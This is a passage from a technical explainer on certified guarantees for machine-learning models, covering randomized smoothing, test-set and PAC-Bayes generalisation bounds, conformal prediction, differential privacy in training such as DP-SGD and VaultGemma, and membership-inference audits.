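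Smaller changes to the procedure can also break the proof. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows why the usual formula can then fail. If a system discards nine copies out of ten and classifies 90% of the remainder as A, only 9% of all copies are kept and classified as A. The theorem applies to that 9%, not the 90%, because an attacker who alters the image can also change the share of copies that survive the filter.

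In their simplest counterexample, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which get one label, and above 1, which get the other. At x = −0.1, 57.6% of the surviving copies have the first label, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority switches at x = 0, only 0.1 away. The correct calculation uses shares of all copies, which are 18.4% for the first label and 13.6% for the second:

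R = ½ × (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1

Khilji and colleagues also found that labels changed inside radii calculated from the votes left after filtering with AuditVotes, a publicly released filter. The usual formula remains valid for some filters, including any that keeps a convex set of inputs. For the others, counting the discarded copies in the total restores a valid certificate without extra runs of the network, although the radius is often smaller.

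## Bounds on error with new data

A robustness certificate covers changes to an existing input. Users also need to know how often a model will be wrong on new inputs, and aviation regulators ask developers to quantify this. The simplest way to do so is to test the model on labelled examples not used in its training.

### A test set as a certificate

Suppose a model gets 2% of 10,000 test examples wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of independent quantities, turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the n test examples,

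true error ≤ test error + √( ln(1/β) / 2n )

For 99.9% confidence, β is 0.001 and ln(1/β) is 6.9. The margin is √(6.9/20,000) = 0.019, so the true error is at most about 3.9%. Hoeffding's inequality is based on the most variable case, an error rate of 50%, so it is loose when errors are rare. The binomial calculation behind the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2.5% for the same data.

Neither calculation depends on the model's size, design or training. Both assume that the labels are right, that the examples are drawn independently from the population the model will be used on, and that nobody used those examples to build or choose the model.

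### Reusing the test set

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that developers often break the last assumption by tuning on the test set, which inflates many published results for certified training.

If a team fixes 1,000 models in advance and tests them all on the same 10,000 examples, the margin grows only from 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points. Each model gets a thousandth of the allowed failure probability β, so ln(1/β) becomes ln(1,000/β), or 13.8. The guarantee then covers all 1,000 models, including whichever did best.

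The damage can be much greater if the team uses earlier scores to design later models. As an extreme case, suppose the labels are coin flips, so no model can be right more than half the time on new data. An analyst submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, which typically score about 0.4 points above or below 50%. The analyst then reverses every set that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined model scores about 60% on the test set but only 50% on new data. In the worst case, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the gap after k such submissions grows like √(k/n) instead of √(ln k/n), and the bound guarantees nothing once k reaches n.

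A fresh test set for every model would solve the problem but require far more data. About 18,000 examples are enough to measure 1,000 models fixed in advance to within 2 points at 99.9% confidence, by the formulas in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019). Fresh sets for 1,000 successive models would need 18 million. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes Thresholdout, a method that needs less data, in which the analyst accesses the test set only through a program. The program returns the training score unless the test score is clearly different, and it adds noise when it uses the test score, so each answer reveals little about the test examples.

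Reusing test sets has done much less harm in practice than the worst case allows. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers have reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images. When others collected new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell, but the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) recounts this result and suggests that overfitting is rare partly because competing models make similar mistakes. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) cites similar evidence from classification contests on the competition website Kaggle. This is good evidence that benchmark rankings hold up on new data, but a developer who needs a guarantee still needs a held-out test set that is used only once.

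### Why counting parameters fails

When labelled examples are too scarce to set aside, a developer can compute a bound from the training data instead. But training chose the model precisely because it does well on those examples. The obvious remedy is to apply the correction for 1,000 models to every model that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 60,000 training examples, the margin is

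√( 32,000,000 × ln 2 / 120,000 ) ≈ 13.6

or 1,360 percentage points. For a margin below 50 points, the network could have only about 1,350 parameters.

A useful bound has to take account of which parameters training found, because even a more refined count would not help if it depended only on the network's design. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary image classifiers can learn randomly assigned labels perfectly. With ten classes, such a network has no training error and a true error of 90%. A bound that holds for every network of that design, on any data, must therefore allow a gap of at least 90 percentage points between training error and true error. Bounds based on the size of the trained weights do take account of the parameters, but Bazinet and colleagues note that they are generally vacuous and sometimes move in the opposite direction to the true error.

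### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the count with a measure of how much the model depends on the training data. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over models, called the prior P. Training produces a second distribution Q, for example the trained network with a little random noise in every weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is large when Q concentrates on models to which P gave little probability. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data,

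average true error ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

where both averages are over models drawn from Q. Take 60,000 examples, a training error of 3%, a divergence of 5,000 and 95% confidence. The logarithm is 9.2 and the margin is √(5,009/120,000) = 0.204, so the true error is at most about 23%. With a divergence of 500,000 the margin is 204 points and the bound is vacuous. A sharper version of the theorem lowers the 23% to about 15%, which is still far above the training error.

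These divergences might arise if the prior adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the network's starting weights, and Q adds noise from the same distribution to its trained weights. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by 2σ². If training moved the weights by an L2 distance of 10 and the network still works with σ = 0.1, the divergence is 100/0.02 = 5,000. If the network works only up to σ = 0.01, the divergence is 500,000. The bound is therefore much tighter for networks that keep working when their weights change slightly.

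Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, adjusted Q to minimise the bound and obtained the first useful bounds for deep networks with far more parameters than training examples. For one network that separated handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the bound was about 16% and the test error about 3%. The guarantee covers a network that draws fresh noise for its weights at each prediction, not the one that ordinary training produced.

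### Compressed models

Compression gives a bound for a single model without noise. If the prior assigns a probability of about 2⁻ᴸ to a model that fits in a file of L bits, the divergence is about L × ln 2. A divergence of 5,000 corresponds to a file of about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. The developer may search for a compressible model in any way, as long as the decompression program was fixed before anyone saw the data.

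In 2018, Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet classifiers. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues extended the approach to language models by training only a small set of adjustable numbers. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) then gave bounds for models whose training data grow in proportion to their number of parameters, which is the usual way to use computing power efficiently.

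These bounds cover the compressed model, which may behave differently from the original. Bazinet and colleagues extend them to the original by using new unlabelled data to bound how often the two models disagree. The original can be wrong only where the compressed model is wrong or the two disagree. So if the compressed model's error is at most 12% and the two disagree on at most 5% of new inputs, the original's error is at most 17%.

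*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports error bounds for 30 unaltered ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters, including a bound of 30% for a vision transformer with a validation error of 20%. The theorem cannot be right as stated, because it allows the model to depend on the data, but its computable margin depends only on how the examples fall into regions of the input space. A lookup table that stores every training label and answers wrongly everywhere else has no training error, so on the same data and regions the formula would limit its true error to 30%, although it is wrong on every new input.

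### Language models in 2026

A compressed model file usually grows with the number of parameters, however little the model has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording the training process instead of the parameters. A student model generates numbered candidate batches of text from a fixed random seed, and a teacher model trained on real data selects the batch the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the list of selected numbers can repeat the training to get the same student. Each selection takes few bits when student and teacher nearly agree, so the length of the list does not depend directly on the number of parameters.

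Qiu and colleagues applied the method to models with up to a billion parameters. With 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the code took about 1 bit per parameter, compared with 4 bits for the previous best bounds. One term of the bound multiplies the code length per token by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, that term falls from 1.5 nats to 0.4. A nat is a unit of prediction loss based on natural logarithms. For a model of 247 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time, the whole margin was 0.26 nats. When loss rises by that much, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next character falls by 23%. The margin shrank as models grew.

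This is progress in explaining why large models generalise, but the guarantee is narrow. It covers the student model but not the teacher, and calculating it takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The bound applies to new continuations of passages in the training data, not to wholly new documents. It limits prediction loss but not how often a model gives false or harmful answers.

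Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound accuracy on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems. They first trained a large adjustment to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They then trained a second copy to imitate the result by changing only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values. The small version kept 84–97% of the accuracy of the large one. Applying their formula at 95% confidence gives these margins:

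| Task | Problems in the dataset | Size of the adjustment | Margin below measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's measured accuracy, so the training improved the model's accuracy on new problems.

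In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapted five judges with up to 8 billion parameters. Judges are models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. The smallest adaptation of a 32-layer judge uses one adjustable 2-bit number per layer and a 16-bit scale shared by all layers, or 80 bits in total. On BeaverTails, which has 300,567 labelled training examples, these compact adaptations had error bounds of 16.9–22.6% and test errors of 16.2–21.3%. LoRA, a standard way of adapting language models, gave lower test errors of 14.0–14.6%, but its adaptations took at least 800,000 bits, so all of its bounds were vacuous. With only 792 training examples, from a collection called Egida, the compact judges had bounds of 36.0–39.5% and test errors of 14.3–20.4%.

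### Comparing them with a test set

A deployer with a good, unused test set gains almost nothing from these bounds. Lamb and colleagues found that held-out data gave tighter bounds than their training-data method once they set aside about 10% of the examples in each of the two smallest collections. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound were always within 3 points of each other. That comparison used only compact adaptations, but a test set can also bound the error of the more accurate standard ones. If a standard judge errs on 14.1% of 30,000 held-out BeaverTails examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 14.8% at 95% confidence, lower than any of the training-data bounds.

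The case for a separate test set is even clearer for Zhu and colleagues' models. Each of the two training stages ran for 200 steps of 64 problems, so together they used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics problems. Setting aside 4,096 of the unused problems would have reduced the margin from 10.9 points to 2.4, according to Zhu and colleagues' formula for such a set. This approach would also have worked for the larger, more accurate version.

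In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong and colleagues (2021) found that, on simple artificial tasks with around 30 examples, the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees than the PAC-Bayes bounds they studied. Training-data bounds, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, ought to do best when examples are this scarce.

Compression bounds do have one practical advantage because they simultaneously cover every model the code can describe. A developer can compare a thousand configurations and pick the best, even after seeing all the results, and the choice adds only 10 bits to the description. The bounds are therefore most useful to someone who has few labels or whose test set has already guided many decisions.

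### Conformal prediction

A limit on the average error doesn't show which answers to doubt. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, returns a set of possible answers for each input and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability.

Suppose a hospital wants 90% coverage from a model that suggests diagnoses. It has 999 calibration cases that have known diagnoses and were not used in training. For each case, the hospital calculates a score that is high when the model gave the right diagnosis a low probability, such as 1 minus that probability. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

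The proof requires only that the new case and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, which means that every order of the cases is equally likely. The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, and its rank among all 1,000 scores is therefore equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. The list contains the true diagnosis if the rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 900/1,000. Ties between scores can raise this probability but not lower it. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model produces long lists.

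The 90% coverage is an average over possible new patients and possible sets of calibration cases. Once the hospital has fixed its 999 cases, the system's long-run coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over all kinds of patient. If 90% of patients are adults with 99% coverage and 10% are children with 9% coverage, the overall figure is still 90%. The hospital can calibrate separately for adults and children if it has enough cases of each, but it cannot attain 90% coverage for every possible patient without further assumptions. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that when inputs vary continuously and the method must work for any population, such coverage for a numerical quantity would require prediction intervals of infinite average length. No calibration case matches a new patient exactly, so the data cannot rule out that patients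 just like this one differ from those in the calibration set.

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from coverage to other losses, such as the share of false claims in an answer. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use it to decide how far a new model may depart from an older one known to be safe. This guarantee also limits the average harm, not the harm in any single case.

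### When the data change

All these guarantees can fail when the population changes. If the hospital's share of children rises from 10% to 50%, coverage falls from 90% to 54%, even though the model and threshold stay the same. Lamb and colleagues' certificate for a judge stops applying after a change to the model being judged, its instructions or the kind of questions users ask.

Even a careful attempt to reproduce a population can fail. Benjamin Recht and colleagues closely followed the original collection process when they built a new ImageNet test set, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 0.8 points at 99.9% confidence for the original 50,000 images. A larger original test set would have reduced that margin, but it would not have made the bound any more valid for the new images.

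A guarantee still holds in weaker form if the change has a known limit. Suppose no event's probability differs by more than 5 percentage points between the old population and the new one. An error is one such event, so a 3.9% limit on the error rate becomes 8.9%. If instead no kind of case, meaning an input together with its right answer, becomes more than three times as common, the limit becomes 3 × 3.9%, or 11.7%. By the same argument, the hospital's 10% chance of missing the true diagnosis could rise to 30%. To keep it at 10%, the hospital would have to calibrate for a 3.3% chance by using the 967th smallest score as the threshold.

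If the developer knows exactly how much more or less common each case will be, reweighting the old data gives a tighter bound. The developer can know this when the change comes from updating a model. Prinster and colleagues know how likely the old and new models are to give each answer, so they can weight each recorded result by the ratio of the two probabilities. They cap the ratio, using the calibration data to choose a cap that keeps the new model's average loss below the chosen limit. The method assumes that the same answer to the same question would still have the same consequences.

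No such formula exists for changes in the outside world. Unlabelled data from deployment can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether the right answers for those inputs have changed too. Labelled data from the new setting, which amount to a new test set, can settle that question. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four models on the other three tasks in this way. The model trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's measured accuracy. For the model trained on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the original model's measured accuracy.

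## Differential privacy in model training

An accurate model may still expose the people whose records it was trained on, for example by repeating a patient's notes word for word. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any single record can affect the result of training.

### The definition and what an attacker can learn

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

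P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

The differential privacy limit applies to the trained model and to anything people later calculate from it or generate with it. It holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the training data.

Researchers define neighbouring datasets in several ways. One dataset may contain a record that the other lacks, or the two may differ in the contents of one record. Under a "zero-out" definition, one dataset has a blank that contributes nothing where the other has a record, so both are the same size. Swapping a record can change a sum twice as much as removing one, so epsilons based on different definitions are not directly comparable.

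When delta is zero, seeing the model can multiply the odds that training used a particular record by at most e^ε. This puts a cap on what an attacker can come to believe:

| Epsilon | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 30 | over 99.999999% | over 99.999999% |

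Delta allows rare exceptions to the epsilon bound. A procedure that published each record with probability delta, and nothing else, would satisfy the definition with an epsilon of zero. With a million records and a delta of 0.00001, it would publish ten records on average, so delta should be well below one divided by the number of records.

### DP-SGD step by step

DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016, adds clipping and noise to ordinary training:

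1. Sample a batch by including each record with probability q, independently of the others.
2. For each record in the batch, calculate the gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that record.
3. Clip each gradient. If its L2 length is more than a threshold C, scale it down to C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
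4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size, update the parameters and start again with a new batch.
6. At the end, calculate the total epsilon and delta for all the steps.

Clipping ensures that one record can move the sum by at most C, and the noise hides movements of that size.

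The noise can easily exceed the useful signal. With 50,000 records, a sampling rate of 0.01 and σ = C = 1, a batch has about 500 records, so the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of 1/500 = 0.002 for each parameter. In a network with a million parameters, the noise has an L2 length of about 0.002 × √1,000,000 = 2, but the average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than 1. Batches ten times as large would reduce the noise to 0.2, but they would take ten times the computation and, unless the dataset grew too, would include each record ten times as often, which increases epsilon.

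DP-SGD is also slow, because it needs a separate gradient for every record. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) reports that one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training. Bao and Bindschaedler also re-ran 11 published improvements to private training. All 11 worked as reported in the original settings, but only seven kept their full advantage on other datasets or networks. The added noise makes results vary more between runs, so a single run can show an apparent improvement that is due to chance.

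### Adding up the privacy loss

Over many steps, an approximation based on the central limit theorem summarises the whole run in one number:

μ = q × √( T × (e^(1/σ²) − 1) )

Here T is the number of steps. The run reveals about as much as a single draw from a normal distribution whose mean moves by μ standard deviations if the record is present. With q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and σ = 1, μ is 0.01 × 100 × √1.718 = 1.31. The matching delta for any epsilon is

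δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

where Φ is the normal probability function from the section on smoothing. At ε = 6 the two terms are 0.000044 and 0.000034, which leaves a delta of 0.00001. The training run therefore has an epsilon of about 6 at that delta. Doubling the noise would reduce epsilon to about 2.1. Without random sampling, so that every record was in every batch, μ would be √10,000 = 100 and epsilon would be more than 5,000.

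An epsilon of 6 alone would allow an attacker to become 99.8% certain. But for μ = 1.31, an attacker starting from even odds can guess correctly at most Φ(μ/2) = 74% of the time. The attacker can get evidence strong enough to be nearly certain, but only rarely. This is one reason models with a large epsilon often leak less than one would expect from epsilon alone.

The central-limit formula is useful for planning but does not prove a privacy guarantee, because it has no bound on its error for a finite number of steps. It can be badly wrong when the noise is low and each record is seldom in a batch. Most of the risk then comes from the few steps that include the record, and a bell curve fitted to the whole run underestimates that risk. For the training settings of Google's language model VaultGemma, the formula gives an epsilon of about 0.3, while the developers' own privacy accountant gives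 2.

Numerical privacy accountants, often called exact, track the full distribution of the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a result's probabilities under the two datasets being compared. They combine the training steps numerically and round so as to overstate the loss. The privacy guarantee still depends on how the program forms its batches. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most implementations shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, but report the epsilon calculated for independent sampling.

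### VaultGemma

When it was released in September 2025, VaultGemma, with a billion parameters, was the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy throughout. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The model was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. Because the batches were large, the noise in the average gradient had an L2 length of only about 0.04 times the clipping threshold, compared with 2 in the small example above.

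The guarantee is strong for a secret that appears in only one sequence, such as a random 16-digit account number. A model trained without that sequence would have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of producing the number in response to a given prompt. For VaultGemma, the chance is at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 9 billion. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues detected no memorised text in a test with about a million training passages.

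Facts that are easier to guess have less protection, since the probability of an answer could rise from 1% to 7.4%. Sinha and McKenna (2025) slightly overstate the protection in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, when they write that it "essentially does not know" a fact found in only one sequence. The stated delta is not especially small either, because it is slightly more than 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is one divided by the number of sequences in the data (about 12.7 billion).

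These are the benchmark scores, in per cent:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
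| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This is slightly generous, since GPT-2, from 2019, beats VaultGemma on three of the six tests reported for both, although GPT-2's ARC-Challenge score looks oddly high. VaultGemma's 62% on BoolQ is also about what a model would get by always answering yes.

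The largest gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is in factual recall, and a later study found a similar weakness in longer answers. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2's figure was 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles on these topics did not exist when it was trained.

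### How much data and computing privacy needs

The developers planned the training with scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from the resources used. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They modelled the loss as a function of model size, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size.

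For a given amount of computing, the best private model was much smaller than the best non-private one and used much larger batches. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The usual rule for non-private models is 20 training tokens per parameter, but with an epsilon between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

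Adding computation to private training eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and an epsilon of 1, there is little to gain beyond about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise only up to a point, because each record then appears in more of them, so the noise multiplier has to rise. Further progress requires data from more people or a larger epsilon. McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best training setup for a billion-parameter model could use data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

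VaultGemma's developers refitted the scaling laws with new experiments, and the model's final loss was within 1% of the prediction. Its training batches total about 53 trillion tokens, so training used each sequence about four times. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion parameters.

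### Protecting a sequence or a person

An epsilon is meaningful only with its unit of privacy, which for VaultGemma is a sequence. A long document fills several sequences, and Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting separately. The general rule for k records multiplies epsilon by k and also raises delta. For seven copies of a sequence, it gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 0.00002, which is a very weak guarantee. A direct calculation might give a stronger guarantee, but a person whose writing fills hundreds of sequences would still have almost no formal protection.

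Differential privacy also allows a model to learn anything that many records have in common. The model could not learn otherwise, but a rumour about one person that appears in hundreds of emails has no more protection than a fact about geography.

To test how often a fact must recur before a model trained with differential privacy learns it, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. They repeated each fact between 1 and 60 times in every pass through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at 13 or below it learned none, even after 900 appearances over 15 passes. These thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma, because the invented facts made up only 580 examples per pass and the noise was large compared with any possible batch.

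When a developer knows which records belong to whom, the privacy unit can be a person or a device. This is seldom possible with web text, but it is possible with data from Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. Only programs named in a public log can decrypt the data, and they do so inside protected areas of the server's processors that Google's operators cannot read. Outsiders can inspect the programs to check that they add the required noise.

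Gboard's earlier system used whichever phones were available, so some contributed more often than others. Now every device can contribute equally often, with the longest possible gaps between its contributions, which lowers epsilon for the same noise. Daly and colleagues report faster training, better accuracy and smaller epsilons. However, the guarantee depends on the processor hardware, which has known security weaknesses.

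### Public pretraining data

Another way to reduce the accuracy lost to privacy is to train a model on public data first and apply DP-SGD only to the sensitive records. Bao and Bindschaedler collected the best published results for images. On CIFAR-10, private training from scratch reached 82.5% accuracy at an epsilon of 8, but a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 96.7% at an epsilon of 1. On ImageNet, accuracy was 39.2% from scratch at an epsilon of 8, and 81.7% at an epsilon of 4 after pretraining on JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images.

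The guarantee then covers only the sensitive records. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that the model retains whatever it memorised during pretraining. Calling the finished model private can give a false sense of security. Much of the text on the web is about people who never agreed to its use in training.

Most work since VaultGemma has been on private fine-tuning, including Google's own follow-up, which Sinha (2026) presented in June in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*. When Ramesh and colleagues studied private pretraining in September, the model they tested was still VaultGemma.

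*Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters that JetBrains fine-tuned with differential privacy. The model's score for matching the code that programmers had written rose from 69.3 to 74.8, almost as high as the 75.3 from ordinary fine-tuning on a hundred times as much data. But the epsilon was about 30, which is too high to usefully limit what an attacker could infer about the training data. The case for the model's privacy therefore depends on empirical tests, in which attacks did much worse against it than against the ordinary version.

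### A minimum amount of noise

In January 2026, Ertan and van Dijk proved that DP-SGD cannot give strong privacy with very little noise, and that more careful privacy accounting cannot change this. Their theorem covers one pass through shuffled data divided into M batches, with each record in exactly one batch. It assumes that the attacker sees every noisy update and knows the contributions of all records except the target.

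After subtracting those contributions, the attacker has M noise values. If the record is present, and its gradient is long enough to reach the clipping threshold, one of the values is higher by 1/σ standard deviations. The largest of M pure noise values is usually about √(2 ln M), so a shift bigger than that tends to stand out. The theorem therefore gives two possibilities. Either σ is at least

1 / √(2 ln M)

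or an attacker starting from even odds can guess correctly at least this often:

½ + ¼ × ( 1 − 1/√(4π ln M) )

For 10,000 batches, the minimum σ is 0.23. Below that, the attacker can be right at least 73% of the time. The minimum falls very slowly as the number of batches grows, reaching 0.19 for a million. The theorem also holds for independent sampling, up to a constant factor.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Noise below the minimum implies an epsilon of at least about 1, which still allows a moderate guarantee. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.61 is well above the minimum. JetBrains used 0.27 over about 156 steps, for which the minimum would be 0.31 if the batches were shuffled. But Ertan and van Dijk found that noise at the minimum already lowered accuracy substantially in their experiments. They attribute the limit to the assumed attacker, not to DP-SGD itself,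 and someone who sees only the finished model may learn much less.

### A correction to the standard proof

Wang and colleagues pointed out in May 2026 that the usual proof for DP-SGD leaves out the division by a batch size. This division can weaken the guarantee because it also rescales the noise. If the divisor depends on the number of records, the size of the noise reveals information about that number.

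For example, suppose training uses all the records in every step, and the attacker wants to know whether there are 500 or 501 records. The extra record makes the noise in the average 0.2% smaller. Nobody could detect this in a model with one parameter, but a model with a million parameters provides a million samples of the noise in each step, enough to measure its standard deviation to within about 0.07%.

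The problem therefore grows with the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues' analysis of a single step is exact when every batch contains all the records. Otherwise, it gives a bound that may be too pessimistic. In one of their cases, an attacker who accepts missing half of the members could have a false-alarm rate below 20%, although the older proof guaranteed a rate above 40%.

The correction applies when neighbouring datasets differ in size and the divisor changes with that size. Dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the data avoids the problem. So does the zero-out definition, under which both datasets have the same number of entries and the same expected batch size. VaultGemma's accounting uses that definition, so the correction does not affect its stated epsilon.

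### PAC privacy

Differential privacy has to allow for the worst possible record in the worst possible dataset, and much of the accuracy it loses comes from this. PAC privacy, a newer definition, instead assumes a probability distribution for the secret data. The developer runs the procedure on many datasets drawn from that distribution, measures how much the output varies, and adds noise in proportion to that variation. The guarantee limits the mutual information between the secret data and the output, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

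Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, applied this to a small language model that users can query but not download. They made 128 overlapping subsets of the private text, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tuned a version of the model on each. The secret is which subset is real. All 128 versions vote on every token, and the system adds noise only where they disagree. The mutual information is at most 2⁻³² per token, or at most 0.00023 after a million tokens. By a standard inequality, an attacker who starts from even odds can correctly guess whether a record is in the real subset at most 50% + √(0.00023/2) = 51.08% of the time. The system kept at least 74% of the benefit of fine-tuning.

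That 51% is an average over the assumed choice of subset, whereas a differential privacy guarantee holds for every dataset. A model that meets the 51% figure can also still repeat private text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made some versions memorise a test string, and the system produced the string about equally often whether or not the real version was one of them. An attacker could therefore read the string while learning almost nothing about which subset was real.

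## Attacks and audits that test privacy

The most basic attack on a model's privacy is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if all the records come from patients at an HIV clinic. Differential privacy limits how successful this attack can be, so an auditor can convert the attack's success rate into a lower bound on epsilon.

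### From error rates to epsilon

The attacker has to decide whether the record was in the training data. Models usually make smaller errors on examples they have seen, so a simple attack answers "member" if the model's error on the record is below some threshold. Over many training runs, the true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attack answers "member" when the record was in the training data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often it does so when the record was absent.

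The answer "member" is one of the events that the definition of differential privacy covers. The definition therefore requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

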